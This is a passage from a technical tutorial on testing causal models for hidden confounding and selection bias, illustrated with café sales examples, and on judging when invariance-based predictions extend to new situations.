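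If either test rejects, at least one of its assumptions is false, but the test does not show which. Both tests assume that there are no hidden confounders, that the mechanisms are independent, that the treatment is well defined, and that patients of every kind have some chance of receiving each treatment. The parameter test also assumes that the fitted models have the right form. The *Algorithms* page of causal-falsify, a software package that includes both tests, also describes them as joint tests of confounding and independence. Independence could easily fail in practice. For example, richer hospitals may prescribe an expensive drug more often and also have better nursing, which links the treatment and outcome mechanisms even if there is no hidden confounder within any hospital. *Safer Causal Inference* (Karlsson, 2026) extends the hierarchical approach to check instruments and mediators,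 which other methods of estimating causal effects rely on.

### Grouping environments by which mechanisms changed

Experiments often change a mechanism completely in a few environments and leave it unchanged in the rest. Mameche and colleagues designed CoCo for such data. For each variable, the method tests every pair of environments for a difference in the variable's distribution given its recorded direct causes. It then groups the environments in which the variable's mechanism appears to be the same. If two variables' groupings overlap more than chance would explain, the method reports a hidden common cause.

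CoCo needs a known or estimated causal diagram to identify the direct causes. It also needs shifts to be sparse, meaning that a given mechanism differs between two randomly chosen environments less than half the time. Finally, a change in the hidden confounder must show up in all the variables it affects.

Take six café branches, of which the last two are in a warmer town. Nobody recorded the temperature, so both apparent mechanisms differ there:

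| Branch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for tables | usual | usual | usual | usual | changed | changed |
| Mechanism for sales | usual | usual | usual | usual | changed | changed |

Mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. For each combination of groups, let n be the number of branches in both, u and v the sizes of the two groups, and N the total number of branches. The mutual information is the sum of (n/N) × ln(nN/uv) over all combinations. Here four branches are usual in both rows and two are changed in both, which gives

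(4/6) × ln(24/16) + (2/6) × ln(12/4) = 0.27 + 0.37 = 0.64

Unrelated groupings also share some information by chance, especially when there are few environments. If the two changes in sales fell on random branches, there would be 15 equally likely arrangements, with an average mutual information of 0.13. The adjusted score subtracts this average and rescales the result so that a perfect match scores 1 and unrelated groupings average 0:

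| Branches where both changed | Arrangements out of 15 | Mutual information | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.03 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Changes that never coincide score higher than changes that coincide once, because mutual information measures any dependence, including a tendency not to occur together. An analyst should therefore look at the table of groups as well as the score.

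Even a perfect match is weak evidence here, since it would occur by chance one time in 15. CoCo instead estimates this probability from a normal curve, after dividing the score's excess over the chance average by its standard deviation. For the perfect match this gives 3.3 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 1 in 2,400, which greatly overstates the evidence because the normal approximation is only valid for large numbers of environments. With few environments, counting the arrangements is easy and gives the exact probability. If two branches have changed, there must be at least seven branches in total before a perfect match has less than a 5 per cent probability of occurring by chance. Even then, ten variables form 45 pairs, any of which could match perfectly by chance.

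Mameche and colleagues tested CoCo on simulated systems, starting from a base case of ten variables and ten environments. Detection improved with more environments, especially when the recorded variables' own mechanisms stayed unchanged in more of them. The method found no confounders when a mechanism shifted in almost every environment or when nothing shifted.

They also used the immune-cell data from the second section, with nine experimental conditions as environments, and hid the molecule PKC. CoCo found a confounder and linked it to all the molecules that PKC influences in the accepted diagram, plus two others. The researchers then hid each of the other molecules in turn. The method reported Raf and Mek as confounded every time, which could mean that the experiments missed a real common cause. It made only one other false link.

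*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) proposes three measures of how strong the confounding is. One uses only environments where the mechanisms of both variables shifted. It averages each variable within each of these environments, calculates the mutual information I between the two sets of averages, and reports 1 − e^(−I), which runs from 0 for no association towards 1. A causal effect of one variable on the other would also link the averages. The method relies on shifts being sparse, which makes it unlikely that both mechanisms changed without a hidden common cause. A second measure compares observational and interventional data on each variable, so it needs experiments on both. The third uses the known direction of causation between them.

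In simulations with one intervention per environment and as many environments as variables, the measure based on averages had these results:

| Environments and variables | Share of reported pairs that were confounded | Share of confounded pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 83% |
| 15 | 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 68% | 88% |
| 25 | 83% | 91% |

Raising the number of observations per environment from 100 to 500 barely changed these figures. Reddy and Balasubramanian acknowledge that the method may need many environments, because it discards those in which the relevant mechanisms did not change.

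### Separating confounding from selection bias

Selection bias can also make groupings overlap. It arises when the variables being studied affect which cases are included in the data. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, June 2026) presents STRUBI, an algorithm designed to distinguish selection bias from hidden confounding.

Suppose a café chain records warmth, tables, sales and tips, where warmth affects tables and sales, tables affect sales, and sales affect tips. The number of tourists is a hidden variable that raises both sales and tips. If it changes, the apparent mechanisms for sales and tips shift, but those for warmth and tables do not, because a changing confounder shifts only the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects.

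Suppose there are no tourists, but the database keeps only days on which sales exceed a cut-off, and some branches use a higher cut-off than others. A higher cut-off changes the recorded distribution of sales for a given number of tables. It also changes the recorded distributions of weather and of tables for a given temperature, because sales on warm days and days with many tables are more likely to exceed it. Selection shifts the recorded mechanism of every variable upstream of the selection rule, but the mechanism for tips stays the same because tips depend only on sales.

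STRUBI uses this difference as follows:

1. Group the environments for each variable, as CoCo does.
2. Calculate the adjusted score for every pair of variables and collect connected variables into sets.
3. If the average score in a set is below 0.1, report no bias.
4. Otherwise, divide the size of the set by its size after adding everything upstream of it. Report selection bias if this ratio, called the coverage, is at least 0.6, and hidden confounding if it is lower.

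The tourists affect two variables, which have two more upstream, warmth and tables. The coverage is therefore two out of four, or 0.5, and the algorithm reports confounding. The cut-off affects warmth, tables and sales, which have no other variables upstream, so the coverage is 1 and the algorithm reports selection bias.

Nanavati and colleagues illustrate the adjusted score with four environments. If two variables both divide them into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the score is 1. If the second variable instead divides them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the groupings share no information. The paper describes this score as near 0, but the formula gives −0.5. With four environments, two random even splits match perfectly one time in three, so the chance average is high and even a score of 1 is weak evidence that the mechanisms shift together.

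A more serious weakness of the coverage rule is that it can mistake a confounder for selection bias. At the original café, with only tables and sales recorded, the missing temperatures affect both variables, and nothing recorded lies upstream of them. The coverage is therefore 1, and the rule would classify this as selection bias. The same applies to Systems 1 and 3. Even two confounded variables with one unaffected variable upstream have a coverage of 0.67, which is above the threshold. Nanavati and colleagues recognise that a confounder can affect a set with full coverage, but argue that selection then explains the pattern with fewer arrows. This is a reason to prefer the simpler diagram, but it does not rule out the confounder.

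Their simulations avoided this case by choosing confounders whose effects did not cover everything upstream. The systems had 3 to 13 variables, twice as many environments as variables, and 500 observations per environment. STRUBI classified every bias correctly when given the true groupings. When it had to estimate them, it made some errors but still outperformed five other methods. In that setting, it did about as well with an estimated causal diagram as with the true one. Its accuracy fell when the recorded variables' own mechanisms shifted more often. The best coverage threshold ranged from 0.46 with 100 observations per environment to 0.71 with 1,000, so 0.6 is not the best choice for every sample size.

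Nanavati and colleagues introduced each bias into the immune-cell data themselves. They first removed PKC, and STRUBI reported confounding. It found three of the four molecules that PKC directly influences, along with two that PKC affects only indirectly in the accepted diagram. Next, they kept only the cells in the top fifth of PKC activity and then removed PKC. STRUBI reported selection bias and found six of the eight molecules upstream of PKC, along with three others. In the original data, with no bias introduced, it also found three pairs of molecules whose mechanisms shifted together. The researchers attribute these pairs to known interactions between signalling pathways, but they could reflect real hidden causes, dependent mechanisms or errors, and there is no way to check which from the data.

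### How many environments each method needs

The published tests give a rough guide to the number of environments:

| Method | Environments in published tests | Kind of change it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pair test | 51 for the Twins data, 500 to 10,000 in several simulations | Any independent variation in mechanisms |
| Parameter test | 100 and 250 in simulations | Gradual variation in coefficients |
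| CoCo | 5 to 20 in simulations, 9 for immune cells | Clear changes in a few environments |
| Reddy and Balasubramanian's measures | 10 to 25 in simulations | Separate interventions on single variables |
| STRUBI | 6 to 26 in simulations, 9 for immune cells | Clear changes in a few environments |

The grouping methods appear to need far fewer environments because their data came from distinct interventions. If every hospital differs slightly from every other in all its mechanisms, a sensitive test puts each hospital in its own group, and the grouping for one mechanism gives no information about the grouping for another. The parameter test can use such gradual differences if there are enough hospitals.

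Dividing the data more finely is a poor way to get more environments. Twelve months at one hospital share most of their mechanisms, so they are not 12 independent draws, and each month has fewer observations for fitting a model. With only two or three hospitals, none of these methods can distinguish a shared cause from a coincidence. The analyst then has to go back to tests that assume a fixed target mechanism, and has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the hospitals. In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, the direct comparison of outcomes detected confounders more often than either of their own tests when there were few environments.

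## Interpreting an alarm or a pass

Either result needs further investigation. A hidden variable is only one possible explanation when a test rejects stability, and a model may pass because there were too few data to detect a shift.

### Rival explanations of an alarm

Most alarms have several possible explanations, and a hidden variable is only one of them. For example, two of the eight checkable predictions that Peters and colleagues made about yeast genes were marked as false. They listed five possible reasons: noise, nonlinear relations, hidden variables, side effects of the experiments, and a correct prediction mislabeled by their criterion. They had no way to check for side effects, and they would have needed repeated experiments to rule out a mislabeled prediction.

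A change in measurement can look like a change in mechanism. In System 2, the slope of sales on tables is 1 in both groups of branches. Suppose one group counts its tables carelessly, which adds an error of variance 1. The variance of the recorded table count then doubles while its covariance with sales stays the same, so the slope in that group falls to 1/2. To check for this, staff from both groups can count the same tables for a few days.

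The groups may also differ in which cases reach the database. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, the observational part suggested that hormone therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, but the randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Many treated women in the observational part had started therapy before they enrolled, and those who had heart problems soon after starting were less likely to be included. The remedy was to count only women who started treatment shortly after enrolling.

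A straight line fitted to a curve also produces false alarms. Suppose that Y = X² plus noise everywhere, and that X is spread evenly from 0 to 2 in one environment and from 2 to 4 in the other. For values spread evenly from a to b, the best-fitting slope is a + b, so the slopes are 2 and 6 although the mechanism is the same. The mistake is visible in the residuals, because in both environments the curve lies 2/3 above the fitted line at each end of the range and 1/3 below it in the middle. If the relation were a straight line in each environment and its slope had changed, the residuals would not have this curved pattern.

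Adding a squared term removes this false alarm, but a flexible curve could also hide a real shift. The nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction compares the target's distribution only at predictor values that occur in both environments. Here the two environments' predictor ranges meet only at 2, so there is almost nothing to compare, and even a changed mechanism would pass.

The environment may also act directly on the target, for example through higher prices. The tolerant version of invariant causal prediction, which allows a few exceptions, helps to locate such effects. With ten hospitals and up to two exceptions, the analyst tests each set of predictors on all 56 groups of at least eight hospitals and rejects the set only if it fails in every group. The analyst does not need to correct for the number of groups, or for the number of predictor sets, because the true causes are kept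 whenever they pass in the group of unaffected hospitals.

If leaving out two hospitals restores stability, the analyst should find out what happened there. The cause could be a new treatment protocol or a local change in a hidden variable, and this method can't distinguish the two. If stability still fails whichever two hospitals are left out, direct action in two hospitals can't be the whole explanation. The method is useless with only two environments, because leaving one out leaves nothing to compare the other with.

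A short experiment can separate direct action from confounding. In the pricing example from the section on anchor regression, the slope within each group of branches is 1, which is the true effect. In Systems 1 and 3, which have a hidden confounder, it is 2. Suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to put out one table more than usual or one fewer, whatever the weather. The slope on those days is 1 in all three cases. If the ordinary records show the same slope, something such as a price rise or a new coach stop changed sales without confounding the effect of tables. If they show a different slope, there is a confounder. With sales as noisy as in System 1, about 40 days give an 80 per cent chance of telling a slope of 1 from a slope of 2, provided the ordinary slope is well estimated.

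The checks work best in the following order, because each relies on the earlier ones. Faulty measurement, for example, can bend a straight relation.

| Check | Conclusion if it explains the shift | Conclusion if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on new data | Chance | The records really differ |
| Compare instruments and recording rules | Measurement changed | The recorded cases differ |
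| Examine the excluded cases | Selection | The relation itself differs |
| Plot residuals and fit a curve where the ranges overlap | Wrong functional form | A mechanism shifted, or appears to have |
| Leave out a few environments at a time | A local change in the target's mechanism or a hidden cause | A widespread change |
| Randomise the predictor for a short time | The target changed without confounding | A hidden confounder |

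Recording a suspected variable is a weaker check than the experiment. In System 1, recording how many tables each branch owns also made the alarm disappear, but the confounder was still there.

Some confirmed shifts don't matter for the decision. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, a 2023 paper on testing studies against trials, bases its test on the idea that not all differences between datasets matter. In the pricing example, average sales differ between the groups, but an extra table is worth the same in both.

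### Using a trial to identify the source of bias

Where a randomised trial of the same treatment exists, the pattern of disagreement between the two datasets gives further clues. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, estimate the bias for each type of patient by comparing observational results with the trial. They then check whether the bias is largest for patients whose inclusion in the study, treatment or outcome is hardest to predict from the records. A hidden confounder makes treatment less predictable for the same patients whose results it biases most. Under their assumptions, each source of bias has its own pattern of covariances:

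| Source of bias | Bias and unpredictable inclusion | Bias and unpredictable treatment | Bias and unpredictable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded cause of the outcome, more common in one dataset | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| Hidden confounder | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| Unrecorded cause of both inclusion and outcome | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Inclusion depends on treatment and outcome | Usually not zero | Usually not zero | Usually not zero |

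In the Women's Health Initiative data, all three values differed from zero, which fits the known selection problem. After the correction, the values for inclusion and treatment moved towards zero, but the value for outcome did not fall. Demirel and colleagues suspect that a second bias, of the kind in the table's first row, was also present. When they hid age and menopausal status, which influence both treatment and outcome, the values for treatment and outcome rose, matching the table's pattern for a confounder. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no hidden variable, and the method doesn't cover changes in measurement.

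### How much a pass rules out

A pass is evidence of stability only if the test would probably have detected a shift large enough to matter. Suppose a world model of the cafés has a slope fixed in advance, its residuals have variance 5 as in System 2, and a difference of 0.5 between two groups of branches (£5 a day) would change the owner's decision. With n days from each group, the difference in mean residuals has a standard error of √(10/n). The table assumes that the observed difference is 0.2 in both cases:

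| | 50 days per group | 500 days per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Chance of detecting a true shift of 0.5 | 20% | 94% |
| Result of an ordinary test at the 5% level | Pass | Pass |
| Largest shift the data cannot exclude | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The last row is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, which is the upper end of a 90 per cent confidence interval. An analyst with 50 days per group should report that a shift of up to £9.40 a day remains possible, which is more useful than "no significant difference". With 500 days, the data exclude the £5 shift. Regulators use the same reasoning, called equivalence testing, for generic drugs, whose makers must show that any difference from the branded drug lies within a set tolerance.

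The calculation covers only the average shift. If sales shift by 5 units on one day in a hundred, the average moves by only 0.05. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*. Experimental data can show that the bias in an observational study exceeds a given limit, but without further assumptions they can't show that it stays within that limit for every type of patient. A large bias confined to a narrow range of patients could always fall between the observed cases.

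Fawkes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the bias varies smoothly between similar patients. But even in a simulation that satisfied this assumption, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 79 per cent of the time.

A test can also miss a shift because it compares the wrong feature of the data. In an example from Peters and colleagues, X causes Y, and the second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose square averages 1. This changes the shape of X's distribution but not its variance. A test that compares only the variance of the residuals would accept the empty set of predictors, however large the sample.

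Karlsson and Krijthe propose a stronger reading of a pass in their pair test, which uses one patient's treatment to help predict another's outcome. They first check that treatment patterns differ between environments. If the patterns differ, they take a pass to mean that there is no hidden confounder, because dependence between the true mechanisms can only cause false alarms. This reading ignores the possibility that the test passes because its power is low, as it was in their own simulations with few environments. It also assumes faithfulness, which rules out coincidences like the one that hid the confounder in the second section.

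### Why every test needs assumptions

Invariance is a form of conditional independence, meaning that once the predictors are known, the environment label adds no information about the target. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test of this hypothesis can work for all continuous predictors. If a test's false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent for every distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, its chance of detecting any violation is also at most 5 per cent, however large the sample.

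The proof works by hiding information in distant decimal places. Suppose customers at two cafés respond differently to temperature. Set the tenth decimal place of every temperature reading to 1 at the first café and 2 at the second. Each reading now reveals its café, so the café label adds no information and the hypothesis is true. But the numbers have hardly changed, so a test that correctly raised an alarm on the original data will almost certainly raise a false one now.

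Shah and Peters assumed that the label is random. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024), Lee, Cha and Kim prove the same result for fixed numbers of observations from two groups, which is the usual situation when comparing environments. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the problem disappears if the predictors take only a few distinct values, because the analyst can then compare the groups at each value.

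For continuous predictors, the analyst must rule out strange distributions before testing. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews methods that assume smoothness, while *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) constrains the shape of one conditional distribution instead of using a full model. The linear tests in earlier sections can detect shifts because they control false alarms only for linear systems, which is also why they raise a false alarm for Y = X².

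Shah and Peters's test, the generalised covariance measure, relies mainly on accurate predictions. The analyst uses the predictors to predict the environment label and the target separately, then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. In large samples, the false alarm rate is correct if the squared error of each estimated prediction rule shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and some milder conditions hold.

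This test misses shifts that cancel on average. At the two original cafés, the slopes were 2 and 1.5 and the average number of tables was the same, so the first café sells more than the second on days with many tables and less on days with few. These differences cancel, so the test would not detect the omitted temperature variable. Multiplying the café label by the number of tables before the first regression solves the problem. Shah and Peters allow many such transformations, provided the analyst chooses them without looking at the data, and use the largest of the resulting statistics.

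### Testing many variables at once

A world model has many mechanisms, and some will fail a test by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Peters and colleagues divided 0.01 by 1,479 for the yeast genes, so they required a p-value below about seven in a million.

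Correcting for multiple tests makes real shifts harder to detect. In the example with 500 days per group, correcting for 20 tests lowers the chance of detecting a shift of 0.5 from 94 to 70 per cent. When the tests are correlated, Shah and Peters's largest-statistic method reduces this loss, because it simulates how large the maximum would be by chance given those correlations. The method is most useful when only a few relations have shifted.

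Someone auditing a model for safety may worry more about missed shifts than false alarms. To show that all 20 shifts lie within a tolerance, the auditor can run each equivalence test at the 5 per cent level without correcting for multiple tests. If any shift is too large, its test has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 tests pass is no higher.

### Falsification or sensitivity analysis

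Researchers disagree about how useful it is to test for hidden confounding. The older alternative is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes its first major application, in which Jerome Cornfield and colleagues concluded that plausible amounts of hidden confounding alone could not explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

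The first café's records are enough for such a calculation. The plan to add three tables and hire a waiter for £45 a day makes money only if each table is worth more than £15 a day, and the estimate from the records is £20. A hidden variable could account for the £5 difference if its correlation with the number of tables were 0.38 and it explained all the remaining variation in sales. A variable with less influence on sales would need a higher correlation with the number of tables. The true correlation between warmth and the number of tables is 0.71, so an owner who knows that the manager watches the weather has good reason to doubt the plan.

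But the answer would also be 0.38 if the rival model were true and nothing were hidden. Only the second café's records rule out the rival model. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to Bayesian sensitivity analysis, likewise treats a hidden variable's strength as something the data can't identify, so the analyst has to supply a prior distribution for it.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, object that yes-or-no tests, given enough data, reject a study even when the confounding is negligible. They instead measure confounding by a number Γ, which limits how far knowing the hidden variable can change a patient's odds of treatment. Γ = 1 means no confounding, and Γ = 2 means that the odds can at most double or halve. For each Γ, they calculate the range of average effects that the observational data allow, and reject that Γ if a randomised trial's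 estimate falls outside the range by more than chance would explain. The smallest Γ they do not reject is a lower bound on the true strength of the confounding.

If this lower bound is higher than the strength of confounding needed to explain away the estimated effect, the study's conclusion is unreliable. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also suggest that researchers can continue their analysis if they detect only weak confounding. That is risky because Fawkes and colleagues prove that, without smoothness assumptions, the data give no useful upper bound on the strength of confounding. Confounding may therefore be strong even when the lower bound is close to 1.

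Karlsson and Krijthe regard falsification and sensitivity analysis as complementary, and think falsification has received too little attention. Sensitivity analysis is always possible, even with a single environment, whereas falsification needs assumptions with testable consequences. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) extends sensitivity analysis beyond confounding to other assumptions, such as that an instrument affects the target only through the predictor. With data from several environments, an analyst could similarly ask how large a direct effect of the environment would have to be to explain an alarm.

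When a safety proof relies on a world model, falsification can provide evidence that the model is wrong before anyone acts on it, which sensitivity analysis cannot do. A pass does not rule out hidden causes that these environments can't reveal, such as the coach parties in System 2. For those, sensitivity analysis can at least show how far the number of coach parties would have to fall before the owner's plan lost money.

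## Judging whether a new situation lies within the covered range

Even when an analyst runs these tests well, a pass applies only to changes like those in the data. The covered range is defined by the kinds of change in the observed environments, their directions and their maximum sizes. Plans and forecasts often go beyond this range, and how much an analyst can still rely on a pass depends on how they go beyond it.

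### Three ways to leave the range

A new situation can involve a larger change in a familiar direction, a change in a direction that no environment contained, or a change in the causal structure itself. In System 1, warmth is the hidden variable, and the two groups of branches put out one table more or one fewer than the weather warrants. The three changes might then look like this:

| Change | Example | Does the causal slope still predict well? |
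|---|---|---|
| Larger, in a familiar direction | Head office adds ten tables at every branch | Yes, if the mechanisms stay linear |
| In a new direction | A heatwave adds ten degrees everywhere | Not guaranteed |
| In the causal structure | The branches start selling online, so tables matter less | Not guaranteed |

The theory gives its strongest guarantees when a new situation differs from earlier ones in a familiar direction but by a larger amount. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that, in a linear causal model, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the predictors, however strong. The error of ordinary least squares can grow without limit. Fits between these two have a guarantee up to a shift size that depends on the weight γ.

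This guarantee holds only if the mechanism stays linear in a range where nobody has checked it. For example, the pavement may have room for only eight extra tables, and data from branches that vary by one table would never reveal that limit. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) examine how much smoothness would be enough for such a guarantee. They label environments with a number θ between 0 and 1 and construct a case where the data change continuously with θ. Even then, a relation can be invariant for every θ below 1/4 and fail above it, so infinitely many environments from the lower quarter would not reveal the failure.

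They also prove that, for variables with finitely many values, the invariances found in almost any two environments hold in all of them if the probabilities are analytic functions of θ. An analytic function is so smooth that its values on a short interval determine it everywhere. A sales curve that suddenly goes flat at the eighth table is not analytic, so the result assumes that there are no such limits.

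When the structure changes, the guarantees depend on which mechanism is affected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) allows any intervention that creates no feedback loop, does not change the target's average given its direct causes, and keeps its variance within a finite range. The guarantees therefore still hold if the owner decides on tables by tossing a coin, because that does not change the mechanism for sales. Online selling does change that mechanism, so it breaks the second condition. A manager who starts adding tables whenever the till is busy creates a feedback loop, which breaks the first condition.

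### Ten extra tables or ten extra degrees

System 1 shows how much the direction of a change matters. Its causal slope is 1, and ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives a slope of 5/3. If head office adds ten tables, the error formula from the section on anchor regression gives an expected squared error of 100(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 for a slope b. This error is 5 for the causal slope and about 48 for least squares.

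In a heatwave the managers follow their usual habits, but H averages 10 instead of 0. Each extra degree raises sales by 3 units but the forecast by only b, so the first term becomes 100(3 − b)². The others stay the same, and the errors are 405 and about 181:

| Slope | No shift | Ten extra tables | Ten extra degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 5 | 5 | 405 |
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.2 | 48 | 181 |
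| 2 (within environments) | 3 | 103 | 103 |

The causal slope is the safest of the three for the kind of change that the environments covered, but the worst for a kind they did not cover, such as the heatwave. During the heatwave, managers put out ten more tables, which bring in £100, and the warmth itself brings in another £200. The causal slope predicts only £100 of this £300 increase. Least squares predicts £167 because it treats a large number of tables as partly a sign of good weather, which it is in this case.

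The causal slope still gives the right value for one more table, even in a heatwave, so an owner can rely on it to choose between two table plans for the same day. But following a rule that the café must never run out of milk requires predicting total sales, which the model would underestimate by £200.

### When several models fit the same data

If future shifts may go in new directions, is there any method that would still predict well? Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out the best that any method can do. They assume that every environment follows

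X = A + η and Y = βᵀX + ξ

Here X is a list of predictors and β contains their causal effects. A is the shift, the only part that differs between environments, and it is zero in one reference environment. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of a hidden confounder.

As in causal Dantzig, subtracting the reference environment's average of XY from another environment's average cancels the confounder's contribution. This leaves the average of AAᵀ multiplied by β, which determines β only in the directions in which A moved. In any other direction, a large causal effect with little confounding can fit the data as well as a small effect with a lot of confounding.

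Suppose a café chain records opening hours X₂ as well as tables X₁. Two groups of branches differ in their tables but not in their hours, and the records of both groups fit

Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + noise

where X₂ and the noise each have variance 1. Perhaps each extra hour brings in £20. Perhaps the branches stay open longer on warm days, and the warmth brings in the £20 while the extra hour adds nothing. Or the extra hour could lose £20 while the warmth brings in £40. All three models fit the records perfectly, and no invariance test would object to any of them. The anchor regression path is flat too, because no environment moved the hours. Invariant causal prediction is more careful here. It accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, so it names only tables as a cause.

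For a single model, the robust risk of a fit is its largest expected squared error over all the shifts that might occur. When several models fit the training data, each implies a different robust risk. Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest of these. It would be infinite if the unknown effects could have any size, so they assume that the vector β has at most a given length C. In the linear model, the worst-case robust risk of a fit b is then

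γ′(U + |b_new|)² + γ(β_seen − b)ᵀM(β_seen − b) + error in the reference environment

The first term covers shifts in new directions, with squared size at most γ′. Here b_new is the part of b that lies in those directions, and U = √(C² − |β_seen|²) is the largest possible size of the undetermined effects. The second term covers shifts in the observed directions, where the data determine the true effects β_seen. The matrix M describes the pattern of those shifts, and γ is their strength.

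Suppose the effect of an extra hour could be anything from −£20 to £20, so that U = 2, and that hours may change by up to t. With the correct coefficient of 1 on tables and a coefficient b on hours, the worst-case error is

t²(2 + |b|)² + (2 − b)² + 1

| Largest change in hours | Least squares and anchor regression (b = 2) | Ignoring hours (b = 0) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 (b = 2) |
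| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4.2 (b = 1.2) |
| 1 | 17 | 9 | 9 (b = 0) |
| 2 | 65 | 21 | 21 (b = 0) |

As the possible change grows, the best fit relies less on opening hours, and it gives them no weight once the possible change reaches one hour. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the best predictor gives no weight to new directions when shifts in them are large. Its worst-case error then grows as U²γ′, while anchor regression's grows as (U + |b_new|)²γ′. In the example, these rates are 4γ′ and 16γ′.

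Anchor regression's penalty applies only to directions in which the anchor moved the system. In other directions it uses whatever predicts well in the training data, as least squares does, so it can predict poorly when a new situation shifts the system in those directions. It remains optimal if there are no such shifts, and nearly optimal if they are tiny. It also does well if it happens to give those directions no weight.

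With the new method, the analyst has to choose C from outside knowledge, and choosing too small a value leads to underestimating the risk. Kostin and colleagues also exclude shifts in the target or the hidden variables, so their formula does not apply to a heatwave in System 1.

In a simulation with 15 predictors, the training environments shifted the data in only six directions. When the test data also shifted in new directions, the method's error stayed close to the theoretical minimum, while the errors of least squares and anchor regression rose much faster.

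They then used 162,751 measurements of single human cells, covering 622 genes, from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. They selected 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each from the three genes most strongly related to it. Each training set contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and only 20 in which one of the three predictors had been suppressed. In the test sets, 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the cells came from experiments on the other two predictors, and the rest came from the suppression experiment used in training.

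When the test data contained no unfamiliar cells, anchor regression and DRIG, which extends it to changes in spread, were the most accurate. Once the test data included unfamiliar cells, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new method did better than either, and its advantage grew with the share of unfamiliar cells. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance methods rose considerably.

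These results average over 84 combinations of target gene and training set, so they don't depend on a single favorable case. But the comparison left out ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all coefficients towards zero, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from shrinking the coefficients in the right directions rather than from shrinking them at all.

### Projecting a plan onto the observed directions

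An analyst can check a plan for unseen directions before anyone carries it out. The analyst first calculates how each predictor's average differs between the reference environment and each of the others. These differences span the observed directions. Projecting the planned change onto their span gives the part that the data cover, and the remainder is the unseen part.

Suppose one group of branches has two more tables and one more waiter than the other, a difference of u = (2, 1). The owner wants to add two tables without hiring anyone, so the plan is v = (2, 0). The projection and remainder are

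(v·u / u·u) u = (4/5)(2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8)

(2, 0) − (1.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

The remainder has length 0.89, compared with 2 for the whole plan. Tables and waiters varied only together in the data, so we can't tell from the records what tables are worth without the extra waiter. A plan to add ten tables and five waiters leaves no remainder, because it is five times the observed difference. The risk there is that the relation stops being linear over the larger change.

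The length of the remainder also limits the possible error. If the undetermined effects have size at most U and the model sets them to zero, the average forecast along the remainder can be wrong by at most 0.89 × U, or about £9 a day when U = 1.

The length of the remainder depends on the units, however. Counting waiters in hours worked would change it, although a remainder of zero stays zero in any units. It is sensible to divide each predictor by its usual standard deviation before projecting.

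Sampling error is a bigger problem, because two groups never have exactly the same averages. With 100 days per group and a predictor of variance 1, the difference in averages has a standard error of 0.14. A difference of 0.1 is therefore no evidence that the environments moved that predictor, and counting it as an observed direction would make the covered range look wider than it is. Kostin and colleagues' estimate of the observed directions is reliable if the analyst knows how many there are or can separate the real shifts from the noise. They also count differences in variance, so the two original cafés do cover changes in the number of tables, even though the averages are equal.

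None of this works for a hidden variable, because there are no measurements to project. Worse, a change in a hidden variable can look like a familiar change. In System 1, ten extra degrees and ten extra tables both raise the average number of recorded tables by ten, and the projection leaves no remainder in either case. Yet the causal slope's error is 405 with the extra degrees and only 5 with the extra tables. Its forecasts are too low by an average of £200 in the heatwave, but correct on average when there are extra tables. Only the sales figures show this difference, and they arrive after the event.

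With several predictors, a heatwave might change them in an unfamiliar combination, which would leave a remainder, but this isn't guaranteed. The check is more reliable for a planned action, because the owner knows which recorded variables will change. But the owner must still assume that the action doesn't change the hidden variables.

### Models that learn their own features

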